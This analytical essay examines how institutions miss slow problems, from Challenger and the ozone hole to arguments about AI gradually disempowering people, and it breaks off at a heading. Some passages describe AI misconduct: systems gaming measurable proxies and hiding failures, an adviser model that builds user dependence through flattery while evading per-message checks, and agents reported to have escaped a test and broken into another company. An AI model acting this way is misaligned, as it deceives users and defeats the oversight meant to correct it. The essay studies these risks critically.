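
These results now carry little weight. Many Co-Authors is a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's co-authored papers. Max Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that a direct replication of one representative study, which he took part in, had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard Business School found in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct, as the podcast episode *Why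 Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?* recounts. That investigation concerned other papers, and Gino denies the finding.

A different team studied people's own cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). Big Think reports that about 60 per cent of participants cheated for $2.50 a problem if they had first had chances to cheat for less, compared with about 30 per cent of those who had no earlier chance to cheat. This suggests that small steps can influence the person who cheats, but it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would overlook the cheating. The case for the normalization of deviance therefore rests mostly on histories of real organisations.

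### Problems that belong to nobody

Unlike NASA's boosters, many slow problems have nobody in charge of them. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe the "creeping crisis", a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that builds up over time and across places, with no clear beginning or end. Smaller events give early signs of it and public attention comes and goes, but the authorities never fully deal with it.

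*Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, a book the three researchers edited, includes antimicrobial resistance as a case. Each doctor who prescribes antibiotics too freely adds a little to the problem, as does each farmer who gives them to healthy animals. A hospital sees a few infections that are hard to treat, and a health ministry sees the figures for one country, but neither controls farms, hospitals and pharmacies around the world. Governments organise their emergency services around events with a place and a date, such as floods. When a problem grows slowly, no particular office has a reason to take charge on any particular day. Loss of skill among people who rely on AI could be a problem of this kind, since each employer sees only its own staff.

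The concept of a creeping crisis covers both threats that nobody has detected and threats that everyone acknowledges but no one resolves, so it does not separate failing to notice from failing to act. Its definition also excludes slow threats that the authorities dealt with in full, so a collection of creeping crises cannot show how often authorities fail.

### The ozone hole

People often cite the Antarctic ozone hole as a case of an institution missing a signal in its own data. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone over their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978 and had not announced anything unusual.

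Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85* gives the popular version, in which NASA's scientists did not detect the low values because NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, calls the standard story "mostly true, but not quite".

Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, disputed the story in a letter that Friedrich Pukelsheim reproduced in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters traced it to a television interview in which a colleague who had not worked directly on the data gave a wrong answer. He wrote that the software kept every reading. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, as a possible error, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before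 1983. In July 1984, while processing data from the previous October, the team noticed a sudden increase in these flags, which helped to reveal the hole.

The popular story is partly right about the software. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, and it rejected much of the Antarctic data for September and October 1983. The team then extended the profiles downwards to recover the low values.

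The team first suspected the ageing satellite, but soon ruled that out. It then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

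McPeters and his colleague Pawan Bhartia have their reputations at stake, but other records support parts of their account. The organisers of the 1985 conference printed the team's summary, and a 1986 paper identified the South Pole readings as erroneous. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, a NASA report on data quality by Fleig and Bhartia, also noted the station's unusually high values.

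NASA also missed an earlier chance. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre about readings of around 200 units at Halley Bay and asked whether satellite data could confirm them. Staff there passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone measurements, but there is no record that anyone contacted the satellite team at another NASA centre. That team could not have answered immediately anyway, because its processing was about nine months behind.

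The decline from year to year surprised the team. A single reading of 200 units would not have surprised them much, because satellites had occasionally measured such values over Antarctica since 1970. Lawrence Hall of Science recounts that Farman's group went back through its records and found that ozone had fallen every spring for 20 years, with larger losses in recent years. The group had a baseline but did not send its data to the world archive, so NASA could not use the Halley readings to check the satellite.

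The ozone case supports the claim that institutions can lose a signal that individuals have seen, but it is a poor example of the normalization of deviance. NASA's scientists doubted the low readings and never came to regard them as normal. An error at another station, a forwarded letter and a processing backlog delayed the scientists by months rather than years.

### Histories that start from failure

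Investigators study Challenger because it blew up, but few people study the anomalies that did no harm. Vaughan notes that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission. Accepting that a part doesn't perform as first expected can also be ordinary learning, because designers sometimes expect too much. George Morefield, the chief engineer at another booster contractor, told Mulloy in 1984 that gas routinely broke through the putty in test motors for the older Titan rocket, and that Titan had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, but the Titan record shows that gas getting past the putty did not always lead to disaster.

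Vaughan concedes part of this objection. She warns that after an accident, people see everything that led to it and overlook the mistakes the same organisation avoided. Without a count of the accepted deviations that caused no accident, the histories can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often.

The O-ring records show that looking only at failures can mislead. The flights with damage took place at joint temperatures from 12 to 27 °C, which on its own suggests no strong link between damage and cold. The Presidential Commission plotted these flights alone and then together with the undamaged ones. Its flight list shows damage on all four flights below 18 °C, but on only 10 of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters.

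Defenders of Vaughan's view can reply that much of her evidence dates from before the accident. Engineers wrote the memos, classifications and waivers without knowing that the accident would happen, so hindsight may affect which documents a historian selects but not what the engineers wrote.

Observers can also tell learning from normalization without knowing the outcome, because engineers who have learned that an anomaly is harmless can explain it, and their predictions hold. In 1985 an O-ring eroded well past the calculated maximum, and NASA adopted a new explanation and kept flying. Six months before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly's memo called the earlier acceptance of the problem mistaken.

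The loss of Columbia in 2003 is further evidence. NASA had reformed its procedures after 1986, yet it came to accept that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. A piece of this foam fatally damaged Columbia. The official investigation found the same organisational causes as in 1986, but Vaughan worked on the investigators' staff, so their conclusion is not an independent test of her theory.

A better test would track deviations from the day people accept them. After the Columbia accident, NASA created an engineering and safety centre whose tasks included re-examining recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless since the start of the shuttle programme. Counting how many of those judgements were right would give better evidence than the history of another accident.

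## The view that AI removes the signals that correct society

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, argues that societies have always relied on a correcting pressure that nobody designed or measures, and that this pressure will fade as AI takes over the work that people do now. The signal itself would disappear, whereas NASA's engineers had the O-ring records in front of them and young fishers in the Gulf of California could have asked their elders about the grouper.

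### Correction by choice and correction by need

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the term to markets and governments as well as to AI. They think that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, though far from perfectly, and that people keep them aligned in two ways.

People correct these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also correct them implicitly, because firms and states can't function without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. A mine owner who cares nothing for the miners still loses output when they fall ill.

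No one has to intend the implicit kind, and no office records it. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending on human labour. They claim only that this dependence set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

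### The economy

Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee thanks to farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who mostly work for their own benefit. These workers serve coffee drinkers because the drinkers have money, which they have mainly because somebody pays for their work. People supply most of the demand in the economy and much of the labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and that for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to paying for labour.

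AI could break this circle. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to tasks the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may be different because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, households would have less to spend, and firms would earn less from making what households want. Strikes would also lose force if employers could quickly replace strikers with software.

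This outcome can come about even if no firm wants it. A firm that has a person check every decision works more slowly than a rival that has dropped the checks. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a new accountant takes years to train. Employers must also pay social contributions and meet safety rules for their staff, but have few such obligations for software. People who expect AI to take over a field stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

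Wages would be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that relied on wages as its indicator would correctly conclude during the rise that workers were gaining from AI, but it would not see the collapse coming.

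### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the courts and government offices. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their people. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

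Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and an epidemic cuts total wages by a tenth. Revenue falls by 8 per cent, and the finance minister soon notices, whether or not the minister cares about the sick. Now suppose that wage taxes supply only 5 per cent of revenue and taxes on AI companies supply the rest. The same epidemic lowers revenue by half of one per cent, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Revenue now barely reflects what happens to people, even though nobody has hidden or misread the figure.

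The health ministry could still count the sick, and the count could replace some of the lost information. But it would not restore the minister's old reason to act, which was that illness cost the treasury money. More measurement is therefore a weaker remedy for this problem than for forgetting.

The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues write that such states can act more independently of their people. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to.

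Kulveit and colleagues offer rentier states as an illustration and do not test the comparison. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens. Oil income may do most of its harm where democratic institutions are already weak. But the comparison may also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people as police and soldiers. A government with automated weapons and surveillance might need far fewer, and might be able to stop a protest before it began.

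In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument overall but does not think the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. If he is right, a state could keep taxing its citizens as before and still lose its main reason to listen to them.

### Losing influence while living well

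People could lose influence while their lives improved. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their absolute wealth, but their share of influence over the economy falls.

In a hypothetical economy worth 100 billion dollars a year, people decide how to use 90 billion. Thirty years later the economy is worth 1,000 billion, and people decide how to use 200 billion while AI systems direct the rest. People can buy more than twice as much as before, and every survey of living standards shows an improvement. But the share they control has fallen from 90% to 20%, so they have much less influence if they want the economy to do something else, such as use less land for data centres.

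The same could happen in government. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might get faster. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. An oversight board could still meet every month without being able to follow the decisions it was meant to oversee.

Kulveit and colleagues use the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America as a comparison for culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

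People who are richer, safer and better served have arguably lost nothing that matters to them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that an AI-dominated culture of this kind is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people could not change course if it turned bad. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Figures for output, crime and waiting times would not distinguish a stable, comfortable society from one heading towards absolute disempowerment, so they want separate measures of human influence.

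### Why one system may fail to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and public opinion can spread harm as well as limit it. The state can restrain the economy, and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one system can also create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would keep people out of poverty, but they would rely on the state for their living, and it would need very little from them. The government could threaten to cut the payments, and citizens who paid no tax could not respond by withholding it. Similarly, a government that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain power over what they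 saw and heard, including about the government itself.

The systems may also weaken at the same time, because companies want AI for profit, states want it for military and economic strength, and individuals want it for help and companionship. If AI weakens the systems together, they can't serve as backups for one another.

Culture has also had an implicit limit, because beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that can write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep a belief going even if it had no prosperous believers. An early hint of this is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the text used to train new models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Kulveit and colleagues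 say the actual harm was small.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but cites only a 2014 book chapter as evidence.

### Getting what we can measure

Others had described a slow loss of this kind before 2025. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would improve people's ability to reach goals they can measure much more than their ability to reach the goals they care about. For example, it is easy to test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to test which ones help him work out whether he should, because nobody can score that result a week later.

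In one of Christiano's examples, people want less crime, but a police force can more easily measure reported crime, complaints and how safe people say they feel. With enough trial and error, an automated system would find ways to improve these figures without making people safer, such as discouraging complaints or hiding failures. For a while people would spot this and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, choosing measures would become too hard for people, who would hand that job to other systems that also pursued something measurable.

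Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, but their pushes for reform would be poorly aimed. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a time and the early stages would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. The AI systems would also be optimising for the appearance of prosperity, because it is easy to measure.

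In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the pressure on rulers fades, whereas in Christiano's account the signals continue and look better every year. A fixed baseline would not help in Christiano's scenario, because someone who compared this year's reported crime with the figure from 20 years ago would see a large improvement.

Christiano presents this as a picture of the future and gives no data to support it. How easily people can measure a goal may also matter less than he suggests. Governments measure economic output, but only a few times a year, which gives a system that learns by trial and error very little feedback. Clicks on an advertisement provide much more. The distortion should therefore appear first where results come quickly and in large numbers.

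The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while that was useful to them, and people could lose control suddenly, during a war or a natural disaster. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse. As the disruptions interact, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disruption is more likely to worsen the others.

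Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, AI-made fakes have wrecked public debate, and surveillance is almost everywhere. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate.

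People in this scenario would notice mass unemployment, but they could still fail to notice that society was losing its ability to recover, because different bodies watch different risks and nobody assesses them together. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem" and proposes a network of regulators that share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

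One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies worldwide. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become irreversible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh calls this complexity an advantage because it is realistic and should lead to better monitoring, but this does not show that the monitoring is possible. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to other work and lists the early warning signals as an open question.

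In a third version, people lose the ability to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money. AI first writes emails, then manages projects, then runs supply chains, and soon only more AI can keep up. Eventually people have lost the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Everyone could understand the problem fully and still be unable to bear the consequences of fixing it.

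### An adviser that shapes the person it advises

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) puts part of the argument into mathematics, for one person and one AI system that can only give advice. A person can come to depend on such an AI, even though it seems safe because they can always ignore it. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and no single instruction did any harm.

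The model tracks reliance, written ε, which is the share of the person's decisions that follow the advice. In each round the person either does what the adviser recommends, with probability ε, or does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to this rule:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as reliance approaches its maximum.

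The adviser's reward in each round is the person's approval. A plain, helpful answer gets the most approval immediately, while a message that builds dependence, for instance by flattery, gets slightly less. But approval also rises with reliance, because someone who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less. Building dependence therefore lowers the adviser's reward at first and increases its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

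In Oberman's example, a dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises reliance from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units to every later round. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The later gains add up to about 0.097 units over a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and to about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more. So the most rewarding strategy is to answer plainly in sessions of up to 15 rounds and to start building dependence in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ends, the formulas imply that the adviser sends 64 dependence-building messages in a row, after which the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

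Checking the messages one at a time would not reveal the problem. The person's existing reliance on the adviser limits how much each message can change their behaviour, so every message passes the check while reliance grows. A test at launch would also miss the problem, because the conversation then changes how much the person relies on the adviser. The person's feedback is misleading too, because their approval rises as they lose control.

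Two safeguards partly work in the model, though neither undoes the effects of earlier advice. An externally imposed limit on reliance restricts how much more control the person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the reward for building dependence.

However long the relationship lasts, the adviser benefits from building dependence only if reliance raises approval. Oberman assumes this effect and does not estimate its size in real users.

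The model also assumes that when people don't follow a message, they act as if they had never read it. Real drivers might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman's supplement shows that people who use advice this way can do at least as well as the person in the model, so the model may exaggerate the loss.

The proof that more reliance means less power for the person assumes the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, including carrying on as before, which is realistic for a chatbot. But the model also assumes the person's wishes and skills don't change, although the driver in the example has lost a skill. Oberman notes that such a loss would do further damage that neither safeguard would repair.

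The results cover a single relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that, across a whole society, teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values. At that scale Oberman's outside limit is less secure, because the officials who set it may have AI advisers too.

### Premises that remain conjecture

Implicit correction is hard to test for the same reason that it is easy to overlook. If every society so far has needed human labour, there is no data on how a society that didn't need it would treat its people. Rentier states are a partial test at best, because they can do without taxpayers but still need labour.

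It is also unclear how much of people's good treatment comes from being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them, which suggests that votes can protect people whom the economy does not need. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that a state with no need for workers would behave differently. Mowshowitz points out that dictators have treated people terribly even while depending on their labour. Being needed is probably one protection among several, and no one knows how well the others would work without it.

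Mowshowitz also points out that Kulveit and colleagues assume, without saying so, that AI systems will increasingly act without an owner who controls them. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen rejects their argument partly because he expects people to own, and therefore control, every AI system. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act alone because that is more efficient, and that these owners will outcompete those who don't. Even if Cowen is right and owners keep their influence, everyone else could still lose theirs.

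The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI need not cost people their influence, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if no realistic means of restoring it remain. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people might be unable to reverse the change because, by then, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that did not want it reversed. But this reason assumes that AI systems would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues set out to make their case without that assumption. They argue instead that competition and people's growing weakness would make the loss permanent. Their argument assumes that AI keeps advancing throughout, which *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes.

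## The view that people would notice and push back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that two of these scenarios, Kasirzadeh's and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, include feedback that makes each harm worsen the next but none that counteracts the change.

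This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss votes, strikes, boycotts and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. But they write far more about how these checks could fail than about how people might use them while they still work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would use these checks before AI weakens them.

### Restraints that the scenarios leave out

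People act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. Jedlička's example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, he writes, whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames AI for them. A society could therefore resist a loss of control that nobody had measured, or one that was not happening.

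Beliefs can also lead to organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt its training data. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may organise better than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled.

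He concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The Luddites were fighting a threat to their livelihoods, which is hard to overlook, so their example is weaker evidence about people who lose influence while their incomes rise.

Jedlička also expects conflict between groups. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry might defend it against people who have lost work or independence because of it. This would make the change harder to miss, since each side would have reason to publicise what the other was doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect states with AI-run surveillance to stop unrest before it grows, but Jedlička doubts that a society would reach that level of surveillance without serious attempts at revolt.

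Countries also differ in how they govern AI. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a "global and permanent" loss of control. If one country kept human caseworkers in its benefits offices, its neighbours could compare their own offices with those. But competition between states could push the slower ones to catch up, leaving no such offices for comparison.

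Early decisions can last a long time. In 1846, for example, the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by passing a law on the width of track. A law requiring a human decision in certain cases might last in the same way, but an early dependence on software might too. The persistence of early decisions therefore does not clearly favour resistance.

The last mechanism is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Someone who feels that an AI system is monitoring or directing them may start to resist it. But people may instead grow attached to AI. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with non-verbal robots within days, and he considers attachment and resistance equally plausible. Reactance also begins only when a person feels a loss, so it can't explain how people would notice a loss that was too slow to feel.

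Jedlička answers that problem by arguing that people can react to something they expect. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp change in society caused by the belief that extremely powerful AI is coming, whether or not it ever arrives. A widely believed forecast of lost control could then prevent the loss.

His own caveats weaken the case considerably. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they often have before, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. He leaves the question of when each mechanism would prevail to later research.

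### Time for trial and correction

A slow change gives people more chances to try a remedy, see whether it works and try another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this reasoning in July 2026 when he said developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden" around its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

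The cartoonist Scott Adams has claimed that people always find a way to avoid a disaster they can see approaching slowly. One of the usual examples is Thomas Malthus's prediction that population growth would outrun the food supply, which improvements in farming proved wrong. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* proposes, more modestly, that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a bad outcome. It gives the millennium bug as an example. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers corrected these programs before 2000.

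These examples are mostly disasters that people avoided, so they are skewed in the opposite direction from histories of accidents. The millennium bug also had a known cause and a deadline. Jedlička himself mentions fossil fuels as a counterexample, since some of the harm became clear only after societies depended on them. Adams's rule covers only disasters that people can see coming, and the dispute is about whether people would see a slow loss of control coming.

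Whether a change is slow enough for people to correct also depends on how quickly they respond. Suppose a town council reviews its benefits office every four years. If the office hands 5 per cent of its decisions to software each year, software makes a fifth of them by the first review, and the council can still reverse the change. If the office hands over 25 per cent a year, the change is still gradual, but software makes all the decisions by the first review, and the council has had no chance to correct a mistake partway.

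Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies can learn about new risks over time, as they slowly and painfully did with spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. They call this learning cultural "antibodies", but worry that AI will produce new versions of these problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. AI could also speed up the learning, for instance by helping auditors spot a drift in thousands of decisions, but someone would still have to ask for the audit and act on it.

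### What people tell pollsters

Americans have become more worried about AI. Each year, Pew Research Center asks US adults whether the "increased use" of AI in everyday life makes them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table uses figures from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which includes a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 65 and over |
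|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Almost all the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Concern then stayed level while AI use kept growing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, though the wording of that question changed. So the public reacted strongly to a sudden event but, on average, did not become more concerned as use grew steadily afterwards.

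The level stretch in concern is hard to interpret because the question asks about "increased use", which meant something different in 2026 than in 2021. People may have got used to each increase and be worrying only about the next one, or they may still be comparing the present with life before chatbots, and their answers don't show which.

The figures for young adults are harder to reconcile with the idea that familiarity makes a change seem normal. Young Americans use chatbots the most, yet their concern has nearly doubled since 2022. But people under 30 can remember life before chatbots, so children who first encounter chatbots in primary school will provide a better test of whether each generation takes the AI it grew up with for granted.

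*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. When asked how much control they thought they had in whether AI is used in their lives, 13 per cent said "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 30 per cent said "some", and 57 per cent said "not too much" or "none". Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 per cent a year earlier.

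Kennedy and colleagues asked people who saw AI as a high risk to society to explain why. The most common worry, that AI would weaken human skills and connections, is close to a slow loss of control. Forty per cent of all respondents expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions, while 19 per cent expected it to make them better. These answers suggest that the idea occurs to at least some ordinary people.

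People can hold such worries and keep using AI. In the same survey, 73 per cent said they would let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

British opinion has moved in the same direction. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. But the most common reason people gave for limiting their use was data privacy and security, followed by a preference for their usual way of working, so cutting back on AI is not necessarily a protest against losing control.

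### Insiders and the press

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

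The signatories publicly warned of a danger, but they had a fast loss of control in mind. Their main fear was that AI systems would design their successors more quickly than people could understand or control them. The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time". As with ChatGPT and the polls, it followed a dramatic event. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

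Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that over 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. This appeal also concerned a future technology rather than work that AI is already taking over.

The idea of gradual disempowerment has reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains it with the example of a hammer manufacturer whose competitor switches to robots. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robot capabilities, says in the article that the idea is not yet in "the mainstream consciousness", as the headline also implies. The article is good evidence that the warning is available, but it is not good evidence that many people have taken it in.

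### Worry that has no particular target

Someone can be very worried about AI without knowing which decisions it already influences. The best evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey that asked 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 whether they had heard of eight uses of AI. It found that 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars and 90 per cent of facial recognition in policing, but only 24 per cent had heard of AI being used to assess whether someone will repay a loan, and 18 per cent of its use in assessing who is eligible for welfare benefits.

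Driverless cars were not yet part of most people's lives in Britain, but lenders and benefits offices were already using AI. People mostly knew about the uses of AI that the media covered, which was a poor guide to where software had begun to influence decisions about them.

Yet 59 per cent were concerned about AI in welfare assessments, up from 44 per cent two years earlier. Since so few knew of the practice, most of those concerned had probably not heard of it before the survey. This supports part of Jedlička's view, because people may well object once they learn of the practice, but it also means that their objections depend on someone telling them.

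People sometimes notice and contest a particular transfer of authority. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. The dispute followed Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

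Campaigners in the Netherlands fought SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud, and a court halted it in 2020. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that such movements can correct an automated system in ways its internal checks cannot, because campaigners question the standards used to judge people.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) notes that Americans are also organising against data centres and police algorithms. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July 2026 the push for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among House Democrats.

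In each of these cases, opponents could point to a building, a contract or a named system. They would have no such target if the change were spread over thousands of offices, each letting software draft a few more decisions every year. We can therefore infer little from these successes about how people would respond to the kind of loss that is hardest to see.

### Why awareness may not produce coordination

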